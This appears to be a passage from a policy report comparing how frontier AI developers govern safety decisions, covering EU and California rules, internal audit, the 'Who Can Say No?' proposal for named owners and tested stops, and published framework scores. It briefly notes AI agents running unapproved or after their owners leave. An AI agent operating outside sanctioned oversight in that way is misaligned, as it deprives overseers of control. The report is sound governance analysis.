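| Internal governance | A large developer's framework must describe how the company makes sure that it follows the framework | Much the same |
| Reports to senior officers | Anonymous internal channel for certain staff; reports go to officers and directors at least quarterly | No comparable channel |
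| Internal use of models | The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, and the state receives regular summaries of the company's assessments | The framework must cover these risks |
| Affiliated companies | Their revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold for a large developer | Much the same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
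| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

Neither state requires a chief risk officer, an internal audit team or a particular reporting line. A developer whose safety chief reports to the head of products could comply if its framework described the arrangement accurately and it met its other duties. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues note that California can fine a company for violating its own framework, but that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will" in their frameworks, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

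California's internal reporting channel is the most useful provision for escalation. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and it need not share the report with any officer or director accused in it. But a quarterly summary could reach the board long after a launch. The channel is also meant for employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a customer support worker who notices a strange pattern of complaints might not qualify.

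Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a large group from avoiding the rules by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But the duties fall on the company that trained the model, so a sister company that only sells products may have no duty to publish a framework. The EU's approach suits a group with several divisions better in this respect, because the AI Office supervises products that use a general-purpose model if the model and product come from the same company or group.

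A developer can write one document for both Europe and California. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how, drawing mainly on the EU Code and to a lesser extent on existing frameworks and SB 53. It includes a section on who is responsible for risk.

### Three lines and an internal audit team

Schuett would apply the three-lines model to AI companies. Research and product teams would form the first line, and specialists in risk, compliance and similar fields would form the second. Three of the Code's four responsibilities correspond closely to these lines, and the fourth is the board's oversight above them. Schuett expects the three-lines model to reveal risks that nobody covers, improve how companies manage risks and help the board supervise executives.

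Schuett argues for the third line in a separate article, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*. Internal auditors could discover that a safety procedure does not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett also warns that auditors add friction, that they may come under the influence of the executives they check, and that their usefulness is limited by their ability to recognise bad practice.

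A safety tester checks whether a model can help someone make a weapon, while an auditor might choose 30 past launches at random and check whether the right people saw the test results, whether anyone changed the pass mark, and whether the product team made the fixes it had promised. At Meta, such an audit could show whether product teams answer the automated risk questionnaire truthfully.

### Named owners, tested stops and two clocks

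*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control, which is the ability to monitor and shut down an AI system, from institutional control, which requires someone with the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use that ability. A company could have a reliable way to shut a system down but lack institutional control because nobody is in a position to use it.

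They want developers to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An acceptable answer needs four things:

- a named person, not just a committee or job title;
- the date on which the arrangement began or will begin;
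- a number that outsiders can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened.

Few published arrangements would pass. OpenAI has used its power to stop work, halting training and testing for 11 days in September, but it has not named the people who hold that power. Microsoft publishes how many reviews it carries out but not how many decisions they changed. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of changed decisions more informative than the number of stops, since frequent stops can result from either alert supervisors or poor earlier work.

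The first proposed measure is a record of every consequential decision, written before anyone acts on the decision. It covers the evidence, the challenge to the decision, the decision-maker's name, whether the company could still stop or undo the step, and, later, what happened. It should include earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to call minor. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the launch. The public summary omits challengers' names to protect junior staff, but names anyone who overrides a serious warning.

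AI agents need a similar record because they can keep running after the person who started them changes jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each agent to have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations found agents that nobody had approved, but they call the survey rough because a company that sells control tools paid for it.

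The second measure is an independent supervisor inside each laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI committed to the same first step. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but point out that a bank supervisor has three things these evaluators lack: pay that does not come from the bank, an established process for escalating from questions to orders, and the power to act. They would pay AI supervisors from a shared fund and let them stop a laboratory from training above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a test environment.

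An oversight body may have a power on paper and still not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. This is a good reason to test a stop order before an emergency.

Under the third measure, developers would publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose one model takes ten months to build and three to check, and its successor takes four months to build but still three to check. The checkers then have much less time to spare. If the company starts training a third model before the checkers have resolved their important findings on the second, it has what Rosenbacke and colleagues call "review debt". Each company would announce in advance which checks it must finish before the next big step. Rosenbacke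 and colleagues do not claim that any particular ratio of building time to checking time is dangerous.

A developer could publish its named owners and two clocks immediately. The supervisor's power to stop would need a contract at first and eventually a law, because a company could otherwise withdraw when the stop mattered most. The proposal is untested, and Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the theories they cite do not show that it would work. They list 50 older safeguards, from football referees to nuclear launch keys, but only as illustrations. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may benefit if companies adopt the proposal.

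### The designs in a company with four divisions

A hypothetical company has one model division and three product divisions, which sell a cloud service, a consumer assistant and office software. A week before all three launch a new model, testers in the cloud division find that the model will help a user break into computer networks if a customer switches off one filter. The other two products keep the filter on.

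| | EU Code | Three lines | *Who Can Say No?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the risk | The executives in charge of research and products | All four divisions, each for its own work | One named person for the model's release and one for each product launch |
| Challenges the decision | An executive who runs neither research nor products | Central risk specialists | Someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch |
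| Audits the process | Internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate | Internal auditors who report to the board | The independent supervisor |
| Can stop the launch | Whoever the company chooses | Executives or the board, unless the company gives the second line a veto | A named person inside the company and, for listed steps, the supervisor |

The first difficulty is deciding who is responsible for a fault. The head of the cloud division may blame the model, while the head of the model division may say it was never meant to run without the filter. Under the Code or the three lines, both could be right about their own part while nobody is responsible for the combination. *Who Can Say No?* would give each launch an owner, but four owners might still disagree about a fault they share. The company could avoid this by making the head of the model division responsible for any fault that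 appears in more than one product, or that could appear in more than one once the filter is off.

The challenger then has to find out whether the problem is limited to the cloud service. For example, the office software might let customers install extensions that bypass the filter. A central risk officer can ask all three product divisions about this if the cloud testers have reported their result. Under the proposal in *Who Can Say No?*, the challenge and the answer would be recorded before the launch. If the head of the cloud division went ahead anyway, the decision would be recorded under that person's name.

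Internal auditors would probably not hear of the fault in time. Months later, they might discover that the result took six days to reach the risk officer, or that the office division never replied. They could tell the board this without first getting approval from the executives involved.

The designs differ most on the right to stop a release or a product. A supervisor of the kind Rosenbacke and colleagues propose could block the release if the model exceeded the agreed capability limit. That power might not apply if the company had released the model months earlier and the cloud division were now only removing a filter. The company would need its own way to stop such changes. It could let any product head withdraw their division's product, let the central safety group halt all three products, and require the group's approval before anyone restarts one.

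### Objections and replies

A company could fill every required post without changing what it does. The bank studies partly support this objection, since a legal duty to appoint risk officers and committees had no clear effect on risk. A developer could name a chief risk officer, hold an annual survey and write a whistleblower policy without delaying a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that companies should have to show evidence that they use these arrangements, such as changed decisions and tested stops. This is better than counting posts, though a company could stage an easy test or record trivial changes as successful challenges. Rosenbacke and colleagues also expect companies to manipulate the figures, so they want the supervisor to keep the raw logs. Without a supervisor, outsiders would have to trust the company's own figures.

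Extra layers can also make responsibility harder to trace. Several departments approved Meta's chatbot rules, and each may have relied on the others. Naming an owner addresses this problem but risks making that person a scapegoat. An executive who expects to take all the blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that investigators judge whether the owner disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than whether the decision turned out well. This standard seems fair, but it may be hard to maintain after a disaster, when the public wants someone to punish.

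Delay is a real drawback, especially for a company that has to coordinate four divisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that signing their decisions does not slow down surgeons, pilots, auditors or judges, but give no measurements. They also argue that developers with clear answers will sell more, because hospitals and banks can defend buying from them. This could happen only if customers ask the questions and refuse to buy when the answers are poor. Limiting the strictest checks to a few dangerous steps is a more convincing reply, because it would exempt most launches. Internal auditors also mostly review past decisions, so they need not delay new ones.

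Few people can both audit a company and understand frontier models. An auditor without technical training can notice that a division changed the pass mark after seeing the result, but may confirm that a team ran the required test without noticing that the test was useless. Anthropic's 2025 framework illustrates the problem, because it provided for outside reviews roughly once a year but limited them to whether the company had followed its procedures. A company could pair auditors with technical specialists and give them the means to repeat some tests, but most of those specialists will have worked for an AI developer or may hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a waiting period before supervisors can take a job at a laboratory, but admit that no rule would make them completely independent.

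### How outside raters score the published rules

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored 12 developers' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher gave the initial scores for governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The table shows eight of the 12 developers.

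| Developer | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all 12 | 20% | 18% |

A company that copied the best published practice on each criterion would score 75% for governance. That figure exceeds the median by more than in any other area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because other industries have long used board committees, risk officers and auditors, whereas nobody yet knows the best way to measure some AI risks. If so, developers could improve their governance without waiting for new research.

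Developers did best at describing how they decide whether to go ahead, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. Most scored poorly on having people who might object. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic scored above 25%. It was unclear whether Anthropic's officer mainly made decisions or challenged them. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% on internal audit. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% on board oversight.

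These scores rate published documents rather than behaviour, so a developer could score well on promises it ignores, or badly because it keeps good rules private. Google DeepMind lost marks when it removed the names of its councils, although the councils may have continued to work as before. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a company promises a process, not how good the process is, and that scoring involves judgement. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came second for governance. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

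The results are also out of date for several companies. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and Meta, Microsoft and Google have published new versions of theirs. Meta's new version now names the positions of its main decision-makers, which might raise its score.

Other raters reach different results because they assess different things. AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues placed Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute compared developers' published frameworks with the EU Code's rules on release decisions, responsibilities and resources. Three of the eight developers it covered, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, had no framework to compare.
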